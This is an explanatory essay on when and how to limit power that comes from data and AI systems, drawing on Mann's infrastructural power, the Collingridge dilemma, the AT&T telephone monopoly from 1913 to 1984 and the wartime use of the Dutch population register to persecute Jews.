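# Governing the power that comes from data and AI systems, and when to set limits on it

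## What power from data and AI is, and why timing matters

Whoever holds large amounts of data or runs artificial intelligence (AI) systems gains power over the people who appear in the data or rely on the systems. The holder may be a ministry with a population register, a telephone company, a search engine company or a developer of AI models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of data to classify, predict, write and act. To govern this power, a society has to decide when to limit it and how to judge what the holders do with it. Timing matters because a limit may be far more disruptive once many people depend on the system.

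The holder of this power can see information about other people. The sociologist Michael Mann noted in *The autonomous power of the state* (1984) that a modern state can immediately recall a mass of information about everyone in it. The holder can also sort people, as officials do when they use a file to decide who qualifies for a benefit or counts as a citizen. It can refuse them service, and it can set the terms on which they act, as the owner of a computing network does when it decides what its customers may run there and at what price.

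Refusal is the most abrupt of these. In autumn 2022, Ukrainian forces were preparing to attack Russian positions in Crimea, using Starlink, the satellite internet network run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, to coordinate aircraft and drones. Parts of the front had no connection. *Infrastructural Ordering* (Schramm, 2026) describes this as a disconnection, but adds in a footnote that Musk later said he had never switched the service off and had only declined to switch it on over parts of Crimea. The sequence remains unclear. In either account, Musk alone decided, with no government order and no consultation, whether an army at war had the connection its plan depended on.

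### Infrastructural power

Mann distinguished two senses in which a state can be powerful. Despotic power is the range of actions a ruling elite can take without routine, institutionalised negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to penetrate society and carry out political decisions across its whole territory. A Red Queen who can have anyone beheaded on a whim has despotic power, but people out of her sight are fairly safe. The emperors of Rome and China were rulers of this sort. A modern democracy has little despotic power but a lot of infrastructural power. Its leaders cannot kill their rivals or seize their property, but its tax office can assess income at source, which according to Mann no state could do before about 1850.

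Mann sorts states into four types by how much despotic and infrastructural power they have. Feudal states have little of either. Imperial states have much despotic power but little infrastructural power, and bureaucratic states, among which Mann puts the capitalist democracies, have the reverse. Authoritarian states, such as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, have much of both. Over the long run infrastructural power has grown, while despotic power has risen and fallen without a trend. The two are separate in principle, but Mann argues that the more infrastructural power a state has, the more binding rules it makes, and the more likely it is to hold despotic power over individuals and marginal groups, even where stronger groups keep it in check. So a democracy that builds a register of everyone may use it safely and still leave it to a less restrained successor.

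These techniques are not inherently tied to governments. Mann examined literacy, coinage, weights and measures, and fast communications, and found that virtually none of them necessarily belonged to the state. Statistics began as a state activity and later became a tool of large corporations. Techniques also moved from companies to states, as when the Soviet state adopted surveillance and accounting methods that resembled those of Western firms.

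Later writers have extended the idea to private operators. Schramm quotes Mann's definition and applies it to satellite networks, cloud computing (renting computers and storage over the internet) and foundation models, the large AI models that other products run on. A system counts as infrastructure in Schramm's sense if others depend on it across several areas of life, they cannot easily replace it, and its technical design limits what they can do even if no one issues a rule. A big online shop does not count as long as buyers and sellers can go elsewhere.

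Extending Mann's theory to companies strains it at one point, because Mann distinguishes states by their binding authority over a territory, which companies lack. General Motors rules the assembly of cars but not the land around Detroit. Bosoer (2026) observes in *Between retreat and return* that the state still shows no clear sign of retreat, even though governments rely on large cloud companies for basic services, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held 65% of the world cloud computing market in 2024. This dependence is itself driving governments to demand "digital sovereignty". A private operator's power therefore lasts only as long as states cannot or will not override it, though this limit is of little help to someone who needs the service immediately.

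In the wide sense these extensions give it, infrastructural power is the power someone has through systems that other people must use or that hold records about those people. The records matter because someone listed in a population register can't take their business elsewhere, while a cloud provider's customer in principle can.

### The Collingridge dilemma

How hard it is to limit such power depends a good deal on when someone tries. The technology policy scholar David Collingridge set out the standard version of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know what they are while they can still change the technology. Early on, people can change it but don't know enough to justify doing so. By the time they know, control has become "costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy,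 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 its design and use would have been easy to alter, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Those effects are now obvious, but cars are hard to change because they are everywhere.

People often take the dilemma as an argument for regulating early. Adam Thierer (2018), a critic of that argument, finds in the dilemma an implicit call for pre-emptive control of young technologies in *The pacing problem, the Collingridge dilemma and technological determinism*. Collingridge's own answer was different, but Genus and Stirling (2018) found in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma and seldom engage with the rest of his argument.

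Collingridge's argument starts from Karl Popper's view that people cannot justify their decisions in advance and will make mistakes. Collingridge concluded that trying to forecast better was hopeless and that people should instead reduce the cost of mistakes. A decision is "corrigible", or easy to correct, when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and then undo it at little expense. In practice this means keeping several technical options open, preferring many small units to a few huge ones, choosing low fixed costs where the cost of a remedy is unknown, and distrusting experts who serve the organisations that favour the technology. Collingridge's warning signs were long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure, which he found in nuclear power and the American space shuttle, among other projects. A data centre for training frontier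 AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, has at least the last three of these signs.

Croy objects that correctability costs money and nobody can say early on how much to spend on it. If no one in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, no one could have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. This objection seems right against the strong claim that prediction is impossible, and Croy responds by dropping that claim. For most technologies, what people know falls somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. For example, forecasters in 1990 could say far more about the electric car than anyone could about the car in 1908.

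*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reaches a similar view from some forty years of environmental and safety regulation. When a technology is new but the way it does harm is well understood, regulators have usually caught up. They cleaned up cars, for example, though only after millions of dirty ones were on the road. The article counts this as success only where the environment can tolerate the delay. It also lists kinds of risk that regulators have handled badly, including those from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities". General-purpose AI fits that description fairly well, but a population register does not, because a list of people does harm in a familiar way, when somebody uses it to find them. A government that builds one can hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

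### How a capacity becomes entrenched

Entrenchment is the process by which a capacity becomes hard to remove or limit, because people, firms and governments come to depend on it or because it gains political protection. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) recounts that the historian used a related term, "technological momentum", in a 1983 study of electric power. People still decide what a young system is for, but as it grows, it draws in so many machines, jobs and institutions that it begins to shape the society around it. *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991) counts turbines and grids as parts of an electric power system, along with university engineering departments, investment banks, public opinion and even the agencies that regulate it. *Momentum*, a short essay on the concept, gives the example of the American car, which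 became impractical to give up once people had built remote suburbs and dismantled public transport.

The political theorist Langdon Winner (1980) argues in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* that people have the most freedom to shape a system when they first introduce it. Their choices soon become fixed in equipment, investment and habit, and the original flexibility "vanishes for all practical purposes". Winner compares these choices to the founding of a political order. They include details of design as well as whether to adopt the system at all. For example, the mechanical tomato harvester cost more than $50,000 and suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, though nobody had planned the decline. In a computer system, the design details include the programs and who gets access to what.

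A system can lose its momentum. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, by Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, extends Hughes's account to mature systems, which may change shape, meet opposition or shrink. Entrenchment makes limits harder to impose, sometimes so hard that no one is willing to do it. How much harder depends on how the system became entrenched. Data and AI systems become entrenched mainly through four mechanisms.

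*Increasing returns from data and users.* A service with more users collects more data, which its makers use to improve it, and the better service draws more users. The effect is stronger when people also want to use what others use, as with a telephone network. The economist Brian Arthur worked out the general logic in 1989 and called it lock-in, which Genus and Stirling relate to Collingridge's entrenchment. If each adoption makes a technology more attractive to the next adopter, a small early lead can decide which technology everyone ends up with, even if a rival is better. For data, the strength of the effect varies by product. Later records often improve a product less than earlier ones did, and if returns flatten early, a newcomer can catch up.

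*Switching costs* build up after an organisation moves its records to one provider. It writes software to fit that provider's system, trains its staff on it and connects its partners to it. Each step is sensible in itself but makes leaving more expensive. Collingridge traced entrenchment to this sort of interdependence, in which people cannot change one mature technology without changing many others. Similarly, once a government's tax office, health service and police all look people up by the same number, abolishing the number means rebuilding the systems of all three.

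*Dependence of the state on the operator.* *Infrastructural Capture* (Späth and Molinero Junior, 2025) describes a loop in the United States. Public agencies hand a complex function to a firm with better technology and come to depend on it, which gives the firm political leverage that it uses to win more outsourced work. The paper argues that earlier corporate giants did not have this hold on the government. The United Fruit Company built railways and ports across Central America and intervened in the region's politics, but Washington never needed it to run the American administration. The paper offers more argument than measurement for the loop, and a firm that depends on government contracts can also lose them. Still, a government that restricts its own supplier interrupts its own work, and ministers know this when they consider setting a limit.

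Firms that grew large on earlier products can bring their political influence to a new technology while it is still young. Such influence is usually expected later, once an industry has jobs and profits to defend. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and to go to particular firms and customers, while its harms are delayed and spread thinly, so its defenders have the stronger reason to organise. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) found industry in a commanding position much sooner. A US Senate subcommittee held six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and the hearings cast some alternative forms of regulation as infeasible or even anti-American. An analysis of testimony cannot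 show that it changed a senator's mind, but this one gives some reason to doubt the assumption, which is one half of Collingridge's dilemma, that control is easy while a technology is young.

### A worked example of timing

A small calculation, purely illustrative and with invented numbers, helps to show what people disagree about when they disagree over timing. Suppose a legislature can adopt an early constraint, a limit that comes before people widely depend on the capacity, at a cost of E = 10. Without it, a harm of H = 200 threatens with probability p. If the threat appears, the legislature can still adopt a late constraint, on a capacity that has become entrenched, at a cost of L = 40, and this works with probability q. The expected cost of waiting is then

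p · [L + (1 − q) · H].

The early rule may miss, because its authors wrote it before they understood the technology. Call the probability that it fits the problem r. If it fits, the threat never arises. If it does not, society has spent E and is otherwise where waiting would have left it, so acting early has an expected cost of E + (1 − r) · p · [L + (1 − q) · H]. That is less than the cost of waiting when

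E < r · p · [L + (1 − q) · H].

If an early rule is certain to fit (r = 1) and a late rule works half the time (q = 0.5), the bracket is 40 + 100 = 140. Acting early is better when p exceeds 10/140, or 7.1%. The table gives this threshold for other values.

| | Late rule works half the time (q = 0.5) | Late rule works nine times in ten (q = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Early rule certain to fit (r = 1) | 7.1% | 16.7% |
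| Early rule fits half the time (r = 0.5) | 14.3% | 33.3% |

At a 10% chance of harm, acting early is worthwhile only in the top left cell. Two people who both accept that 10% estimate can therefore reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. People who disagree about timing mostly disagree about q and r, and much less about how frightening the technology is.

Entrenchment affects the late rule because switching costs raise L, while political influence and the state's dependence lower q. If late control became impossible, a concern raised in some proposals on frontier AI, q would be 0 and the threshold in the first row would fall to 4.2%. Someone thinking of the record on cleaner cars will set q high and be more willing to wait.

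London's electricity supply is a useful case for r. From 1882 Parliament passed a series of laws that tied electricity supply to the boundaries of local authorities. Hughes reports that early in the twentieth century greater London had 65 electrical utilities, ten different frequencies and expensive power, while Chicago had consolidated its supply into a single cheap system. Hughes does not treat the laws as a blunder, even though they seem to have fitted badly, because the British cherished local government, and supply systems that outgrew its boundaries would also have escaped its control. So whether a rule fits depends partly on what people wanted from it.

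Collingridge's remedy, a correctable design, raises q and lowers L. At p = 10%, raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the expected cost of waiting from 14 to 6, so the more correctable design is worth paying up to 8 for. At p = 1%, the same improvement is worth only 0.8. The difference illustrates Croy's objection, because the amount worth paying depends on p, a probability that Collingridge thought nobody could know.

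The model simplifies in several ways. It counts only the cost E of an ill-fitting rule, but a real one may also block benefits from the technology, and counting those would raise the thresholds. It adds all costs together, though the people who bear the cost of a rule are often not the people the harm would affect. It assumes that the threat becomes visible early enough for a late rule to matter. And it holds q fixed, although an early rule, even a clumsy one, might raise q by creating an agency that knows the field, or lower it by persuading legislators that they have already dealt with the problem.

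### Limits on capacity and limits on use

Rules also differ in what they restrict. A capacity limit restricts what anyone may build, hold or combine, whatever the purpose, such as a ban on linking two government databases or on training AI models above a certain size. A use limit leaves the capacity in place and restricts what the holder may do with it, as when a law allows an agency to link the databases only to detect fraud. A capacity limit is easiest to impose before the capacity exists, because afterwards somebody has to dismantle it. Legislators can add a use limit much later, but it protects people only while someone can detect a breach and is strong enough to stop it. Which kind is better is disputed, but Winner warns in his essay against considering only use, because the design of a system can settle who has power over whom before anybody uses it.

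## The American telephone monopoly, 1913 to 1984

For most of the twentieth century, one private company, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), ran most of the American telephone network. AT&T and its subsidiaries made up the Bell System. Its operating companies ran the local lines into homes and offices, its Long Lines division carried calls between cities, Western Electric made the equipment, and Bell Laboratories did the research. The local lines gave AT&T power over other firms, because nobody could sell a telephone or a long-distance call without connecting to the customer's line. For seventy years officials mostly left the company whole and tried to restrict its conduct, and they broke it up only in 1984.

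### Competition and the Kingsbury Commitment

Alexander Graham Bell's patents protected his company until they expired in 1893 and 1894. Thousands of independent telephone companies then entered the business. Thierer (1994) reports in *Unnatural Monopoly*, a history sharply critical of telephone regulation, that the independents had 51% of the local business by 1907. AT&T's return on investment fell from an average of 46% in the late nineteenth century to 8% by 1906. The number of telephones per thousand Americans rose from 4.8 in 1895 to 82 in 1910.

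The rival networks did not connect, so a shop that wanted to reach everyone in town needed two telephones. Mueller (1997), in *Universal Service*, argues that this refusal to connect made telephone networks spread faster. Theodore Vail, who returned as AT&T's president in 1907, wanted a single network instead, under the slogan "one system, one policy, universal service". According to Mueller, Vail used "universal service" to mean a system on which all users could call each other. Its present meaning, affordable telephones for every household, came much later.

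Vail pursued the single network by buying up independents. AT&T also bought roughly 30% of Western Union, the dominant telegraph company, according to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*. In 1913 the federal government brought an antitrust suit, and AT&T settled it with a letter from its vice-president, Nathan Kingsbury. The company promised to sell the Western Union shares and to let independents connect to its long-distance lines. It also promised to stop buying competitors, though *100th Anniversary of the Kingsbury Commitment* describes a narrower promise not to buy them when the federal regulator objected.

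The commitment came fairly early, since independents had run half the local business only six years before, but it didn't fit the problem well. Thierer reports that regulators let AT&T go on buying telephone systems as long as it sold an equal number to independents. The two sides could therefore swap systems until only one of them served each town. Access to AT&T's long-distance lines also removed the independents' reason to build their own. The commitment preserved a number of separate owners, but it let them stop competing for the same customers, and that competition had held prices down.

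Other government decisions also favored monopoly. State regulators began refusing to allow new lines where another company already had them, because they considered duplication wasteful. The Post Office ran the whole telephone system from August 1918 to August 1919 as a wartime measure, and AT&T received about $42 million of the $50 million in rate increases that the Postmaster General approved. In 1921 the Willis-Graham Act allowed competing telephone companies to merge with the regulator's approval. Thierer admits that nobody can say exactly what would have happened without the Kingsbury Commitment. Even a better-drafted commitment might not have saved second networks, because state regulators were already hostile to them.

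### Regulation and the case for one system

The Communications Act of 1934 created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and gave it authority over interstate telephone service. The Act treated telephone companies as common carriers, businesses that must serve the public at large on published terms, and required their charges and practices to be just and reasonable. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit (1977) explained in a dispute over telephone equipment that a carrier also had to post a tariff, a schedule of its rates and conditions, and follow it.

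By 1934 there was little competition left for the Act to protect. Regulators limited AT&T's rate of return, which restrained its prices, but they did not try to bring rivals back. In the early 1970s the FCC said it could not effectively regulate the prices of Western Electric, AT&T's own supplier. AT&T also used its tariff against competitors by writing into it a ban on attaching any device that AT&T had not supplied. The makers of the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece so that others in the room could not overhear, argued their case before the FCC in November 1951 and waited four years for a decision. The FCC ruled against them, and they had to go to court to get the decision overturned.

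AT&T had a serious case for keeping the system together. It considered itself a natural monopoly, a business that one firm can run more cheaply than several. The Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"* describes the company's argument that competition would end its cross-subsidies. AT&T charged more than cost for long-distance, urban and business service, and used the surplus to keep local, rural and residential service cheap. A competitor free to enter only the profitable markets would drive down prices there, and the subsidy would disappear. A single company could also plan the network as a whole and pay for long-term research. Bell Labs produced the transistor, the solar cell and much of the basic science behind modern communications.

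Thierer replies that government built the monopoly it was supposed to restrain, through exclusive licences, guaranteed revenues and rates that no newcomer could match. Economists at the time did not all agree that large telephone companies were cheaper to run. J. Maurice Clark wrote in 1923 that they showed "no signs of economy with increased size, but rather the opposite". Mueller adds that competition spread the network across the country before regulated monopoly began.

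The figures support Mueller on geography, but they also partly support AT&T. In 1920 there were only 124 telephones per thousand people, while by the eve of the break-up 92% of households had one. Most of that growth happened under the regulated monopoly, though sixty years of rising incomes would have put telephones in many homes under any system.

### The 1949 suit and the 1956 decree

In January 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing firms. It also wanted AT&T to buy equipment by competitive bidding and to license its patents to anyone at a reasonable royalty. The department alleged that the Bell System had closed the equipment market, since its operating companies bought from Western Electric and it refused to license patents to rivals.

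By 1956 it was very late to set limits on AT&T's power in telephony. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, report that AT&T then controlled 98% of the country's long-distance facilities and 85% of its local ones, and that Western Electric made more than 90% of telecommunications equipment. AT&T had 598,000 employees.

The government depended on AT&T for military work as well as telephone service. Bell Labs had helped invent the Allies' radar systems, and the company now ran Sandia, one of the main nuclear weapons laboratories. In 1952 AT&T won a freeze on the antitrust suit because of the Korean War, with the Defense Department's support. After a new administration took office in 1953, the attorney general asked the company what concessions it could make "with no real injury". The defense secretary advised that separating Western Electric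 would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". In June 1954 AT&T submitted terms it could accept, and the settlement broadly followed them.

The settlement was a consent decree, an agreement that a court enforces. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license its 7,820 existing patents, 1.3% of all unexpired US patents, free of charge to anyone except three large firms that already had licensing agreements with it. It had to license later patents at reasonable royalties and could not enter any business outside regulated telecommunications. A House subcommittee investigated and in 1959 called the decree "devoid of merit" because it left the equipment monopoly in place.

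That verdict was fair for telephones, but the same decree also constrained AT&T in computing while that industry was just starting. AT&T was not an active seller of computers, so its managers did not regard the ban as much of a concession. Twenty years later they badly wanted to be rid of it. About 58% of the free patents had their main use outside telecommunications, because war work and basic research had taken Bell Labs into many other fields.

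The decree's ban was a capacity limit, since it stopped AT&T from building a computer business for any purpose. The licensing rule was a use limit, because AT&T still owned the patents but could no longer use them to keep others out.

### What the free patents changed

Authorities usually impose compulsory licensing together with a break-up, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the licensing. AT&T stayed whole in 1956, so Watzinger and colleagues could isolate that effect more easily. They measured follow-on invention by counting how often other companies' later patents cited Bell patents. Inventors had to cite a Bell patent they built on, even after it became free.

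The study took Bell patents published before 1949, so that the lawsuit could not have affected what the company chose to patent. It matched each one with other firms' patents from the same year and technology class that had received the same number of citations up to 1949. This worked for 4,533 of the 4,731 Bell patents, with 70,180 patents in the comparison group. The estimate was then

effect = (change in citations to Bell patents) − (change in citations to matched patents),

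where the change is from 1949–1954 to 1955–1960. Patents attract fewer citations as they age, so both groups declined, but the Bell patents declined less. Without the decree, each would have received about 0.115 citations a year from other companies. It received 0.020 more, and 0.020/0.115 is about 17%.

| Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Citations by all other companies | +17% |
| Citations by young, small companies and individual inventors | +32% |
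| Citations by other, mostly larger or older companies | +6% |
| Citations by firms that already had access to Bell's patents | No effect found |
| Citations from telecommunications equipment | No increase found |
| All patent applications in fields with a free Bell patent | About +25% |

The main worry with such a comparison is that Bell's fields were about to flourish anyway, but there is fairly good evidence against this. Citations to the two groups moved closely together from 1949 to 1954. General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and International Telephone and Telegraph, which already had access to the patents, did not start citing them more. The increase began in 1955, a year before the decree, but AT&T had offered licensing in 1954 and the *New York Times* reported the settlement talks in May 1955.

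Small newcomers accounted for about 70% of the increase, though they made only a third of the citations. Before the decree, AT&T had preferred to exchange licences with firms that had their own patents to offer, and start-ups had few.

The result for telecommunications equipment is the most useful for judging the decree. Watzinger and colleagues sorted the citing patents by how likely they were to be useful in making such equipment, and found that almost all the additional citations came from patents unrelated to it. A rival could now build a telephone with Bell's technology, but the Bell operating companies would neither buy it nor connect it to their lines. The limit on the use of patents did little in the one market where AT&T also controlled the customers. The researchers found no sign that telephony had simply run out of ideas, since Bell's own patenting in the field did not decline.

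The transistor's history suggests that the assurance of getting a licence was a more important part of the remedy than the price. AT&T was anxious not to provoke the government during the lawsuit, and in 1952 it began licensing the transistor on standard terms. More than 100 people from 40 companies came to a nine-day meeting about the technology, and 30 companies then took licences for an advance payment of $25,000. Citations to transistor-related patents rose by an estimated 52% from 1953, with no strong further jump when the licences became free in 1956. Watzinger and colleagues warn against taking the 52% at face value, because citations to such an exceptional invention might have outpaced those to its comparison group anyway. Still, Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, credited the 1949 suit with letting the independent semiconductor industry "really get started".

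Patent applications kept growing faster in fields with a free Bell patent than in neighbouring fields after 1960, the average expiry date of the Bell patents in the study's main sample. The published version of the study, by Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), also finds a lasting increase, but only in markets outside telecommunications. The 2017 paper's upper estimate of the value of the additional patents is $5.7 billion, which assumes that none of them would have existed without the decree.

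The study can't fully separate the effect of the licences from that of the ban on new businesses. A start-up that built on Bell's electronics patents after 1956 also knew that AT&T could not enter its market and drive it out. The transistor licences came before the ban, which suggests that access to the patents had its own effect, but the lawsuit was already making AT&T careful. The harm done by the ban is even harder to estimate. Bell's own patenting grew only slightly more slowly than expected, and shifted towards telecommunications. Nobody knows what Bell Labs would have done with computers if AT&T had been allowed to sell them.

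### Carterfone and the first competitors

In 1968 the FCC ruled against AT&T's ban on outside equipment in a case about the Carterfone, a device that linked two-way radios to the telephone network. AT&T had told customers that using the device broke the tariff. According to the website History of Computer Communications, the FCC ruled that the ban was, and always had been, "unreasonable, unlawful, and unreasonably discriminatory". Customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental", a phrase the First Circuit later quoted.

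The FCC also allowed the carriers to write new rules to protect the network from harm. AT&T's new tariffs took effect in January 1969 and required an AT&T-supplied protective device between its lines and anyone else's equipment. One commissioner, Nicholas Johnson, dissented from the FCC's order on the "Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions (1968). History of Computer Communications' *AT&T and Computer Inquiry I 1969* describes dozens of start-ups that saw a chance to sell modems, followed by years of effort to get an unobstructed market. Other firms complained that AT&T was slow to deliver the protective devices. By 1979 the FCC had set up a programme to register safe equipment, which made the devices unnecessary. The limit on an entrenched company had worked, but AT&T had kept control of how rivals connected for about a decade.

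Long-distance service opened to competition in a similar way. In 1969, a small company called Microwave Communications, Inc. (MCI) won permission to link offices in St. Louis and Chicago by private line. American Heritage explains that microwave transmission made this affordable because a competitor no longer had to copy AT&T's vast network of landlines. But MCI still needed AT&T's local lines at both ends of each call. When MCI began offering ordinary long-distance calls, the FCC tried to stop it, but an appeals court overruled the FCC in 1977.

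### The break-up

The Justice Department sued AT&T again in November 1974, when the company was the largest private employer in the United States, with a million workers. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, put its share at more than 85% of local service, about 85% of long-distance service and 82% of equipment. The department wanted AT&T to give up both Western Electric and the local companies. According to the Congressional Research Service (1984), it reasoned that only separation would reliably stop AT&T from subsidising its competitive businesses with monopoly revenue or using its network to obstruct rivals.

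The Defense Department again argued that breaking up AT&T would endanger national security, and a task force from several Cabinet departments asked President Reagan to drop the case. This time the government's dependence on AT&T did not decide the matter. William Baxter, who ran the antitrust division, insisted on continuing, and the attorney general supported him, mainly to defend the Justice Department's independence from the rest of the Cabinet. In September 1981 Judge Harold Greene refused to dismiss the case, finding that the government's evidence showed repeated violations and that AT&T would now have to rebut it.

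AT&T's managers chose to settle. They were willing to give up the local companies, which would be worth less once competition ended the subsidies from long-distance calls, but they wanted to keep Western Electric and Bell Labs. They also wanted to sell computers, which the 1956 decree still forbade. That ban had mattered little to the company in 1956, but by 1982 the government could offer to lift it as part of a settlement. Limiting AT&T's computing business early had therefore made it easier to restrict its telephone business later.

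The new decree, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982), broke up AT&T on 1 January 1984. AT&T gave up its local companies, which became seven regional ones. The regional companies had to give every long-distance carrier access "equal in type, quality, and price" to AT&T's, and they could not make telephone equipment or offer long-distance service.

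This time telecommunications changed. Western Electric's share of the Bell companies' equipment purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986, and the number of firms making telephone apparatus rose from 259 to 403 between 1982 and 1987. Watzinger and Schnitzer compared patenting in technologies where Bell had been active with patenting in similar technologies where it had not. After the break-up, US patents in Bell's fields rose by 19% relative to the others (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%). Patenting by Bell's successor companies fell by about 24%, but the number of top inventions they produced did not fall. Those who had feared for Bell Labs were therefore partly right, though patenting by other firms rose by more than Bell's fell. Patents are only a rough measure of progress, and other things changed in the 1980s, but research spending in the industry also rose sharply after the break-up.

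Telephone users, however, paid more for local service and were less satisfied with it, the Federal Judicial Center reports. *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (ProMarket, 2023), by the same researchers as the patent study, advises caution because a break-up can be enormously costly and is justified only if nothing cheaper would bring similar benefits.

The separate companies soon began to merge. Southwestern Bell bought two of the other regional companies. The 1982 decree had forbidden AT&T to buy back any of its local companies, but in 2005 Southwestern Bell's successor bought AT&T instead, took its name, and acquired BellSouth a year later. Two other regional companies became part of Verizon, which also bought MCI. Truth on the Market's *The Ghosts of Antitrust Past* (2020) takes these mergers as evidence that the break-up only replaced one national monopoly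 with seven regional ones, and that the advantages of a national network led them to recombine.

The mergers show that the number of companies was unstable, not that the old monopoly returned. AT&T and Verizon compete, and neither owns a manufacturer that supplies nearly all the country's telephone equipment. The break-up only had to keep the market open long enough for rivals to establish themselves, and in equipment and long-distance service it seems to have done so.

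### The odds of a late constraint

AT&T's history shows that an entrenched network can be controlled, but it gives little reason to count on doing so. The government sued AT&T in 1913, 1949 and 1974, and the company was broken up only in 1984. Watzinger and Schnitzer find that this was the only break-up of a monopolist in a century under the section of American antitrust law that forbids monopolisation. It also took some luck, such as a new technology that had made competition cheaper and a prosecutor who would not give way to the Defense Department. Without these, the 1974 suit could easily have ended like the 1949 one.

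A late constraint may work and yet be much worse than an earlier one, because the harm continues until it takes effect. Watzinger and Schnitzer infer from the surge in patents that society had been missing inventions for years, and would have had more if the break-up had come sooner.

The chance of success also depends on the kind of limit. Limits on how AT&T used its power failed or worked slowly as long as the company owned the lines its rivals needed and had a reason to obstruct them. Separating the local lines removed much of that reason. Officials who can't yet manage such a separation may still be able to keep a company out of markets where it is not yet entrenched. In 1956 they failed to open the telephone market but kept AT&T out of the computer market.

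## Population registers and censuses in the Second World War

Although AT&T kept much the same aims through the seventy years in which officials tried to restrain it, a government database can pass within days to a holder with very different aims. The Dutch army surrendered five days after Germany invaded in May 1940, and the occupiers gained control of an almost complete register of the Dutch population. Their use of it is an extreme case of function creep, the use of data or a system for purposes beyond its original one. Function creep also occurred without a foreign takeover in the United States, where census officials used answers that people had given for statistics to help the army remove Japanese Americans from their homes.

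### The Dutch register before 1940

Dutch officials had kept a continuous population register since the mid-nineteenth century. According to the International Institute of Social History's *HSN Data Sources*, they gave each household a double page and recorded every member's date and place of birth, sex, marital status, occupation and religion. They then added every later change, including marriages, moves and deaths, so the register was continually updated, unlike a census, which describes people on a single day.

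In the late 1930s a record card for each person replaced the household records. The cards still included religion, along with the cause of death, according to CBG's guide for family historians, *Genealogical information on personal record cards*. The new system was largely the work of H. W. Methorst, who directed the national statistics office, and J. L. Lentz, who later ran the inspectorate of population registers. In 1938 Methorst wrote that it would follow each person "from cradle to grave", simplify municipal administration and help social research (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001, *The Dark Side of Numbers*).

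Methorst and Lentz had already described the system in a German statistical journal, in *The National Census and the New Unified System Introduced in the Netherlands* (1936). Young, in *Administration II*, quotes their idea that the data on each person could become complete enough to form "a paper human who represents the natural human". Nobody had built the register to find Jews, but Methorst and Lentz had more than clerical aims. DataEthics' *Population Improvement 2.0*, which draws on a biography of Lentz, reports that Methorst wanted statistics to serve the planning and "improvement" of the population, a common idea at the time.

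### The registration of Jews

In January 1941 Arthur Seyss-Inquart, the head of the German occupation, ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. The municipal cards were not enough because they recorded religion, while the Nazis classified people by ancestry. As far as anyone knows, hardly anyone refused. According to *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006), officials copied the answers from the 160,820 registrations onto the cards in the population register and sent the forms to Lentz's inspectorate in The Hague. The inspectorate then made two copies of a separate card index of Jews. One went to the German office that chose whom to send to Westerbork, the transit camp from which trains began leaving for the death camps in July 1942.

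The index took months to make, and the German security police did not want to wait. Starting in January 1941, they ordered municipalities, province by province, to hand over lists of their Jewish residents. In 1942 they demanded new lists from the whole country, though mayors already had to report every change.

The old register was most useful for keeping the new index up to date. Wimmer, the German official in charge of administration and justice, recommended the index to every branch of the administration, police and judiciary in 1941. He explained that it was closely tied to the ordinary population register, so changes of address would reach it quickly. The routine work of Dutch clerks thus kept the index useful to the police even as people moved house.

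Lentz also designed an identity card, which everyone aged 15 or over had to have from April 1941. The Anne Frank House's *The Dutch government makes carrying an identity card compulsory* describes its photograph, fingerprint and unique number, and the large "J" that officials later stamped on the cards of Jews. According to a catalogue note at Kenyon College, the card also had three watermarks, which made it harder to forge. A Jew who left the registered address therefore still needed a very good forgery to pass a police check.

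### How much the register explains

A much larger share of Jews died in the Netherlands than in Belgium or France. Griffioen and Zeller, in *The Netherlands*, give these estimates:

| Country | Jewish population | Killed | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 140,000 | 104,000 | 74% |
| Belgium | 66,000 | just over 25,000 | 38% |
| France | 320,000 | 80,000 | 25% |

The historian J. C. H. Blom gave most weight to the efficiency of the Dutch bureaucracy, above all the almost complete registration and the identity cards. Belgium and France had a tradition of evading the authorities, and their registration was less efficient. Seltzer and Anderson add that Jewish refugees in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and think the best explanation is that the refugees avoided registering. Croes's figures only partly support this. German Jews survived more often than Dutch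 Jews in Amsterdam, where some German Jews held posts on the Jewish Council, the body through which the Germans passed on their orders. In the country as a whole, the two groups survived equally often, and Jews of other nationalities survived more often than either.

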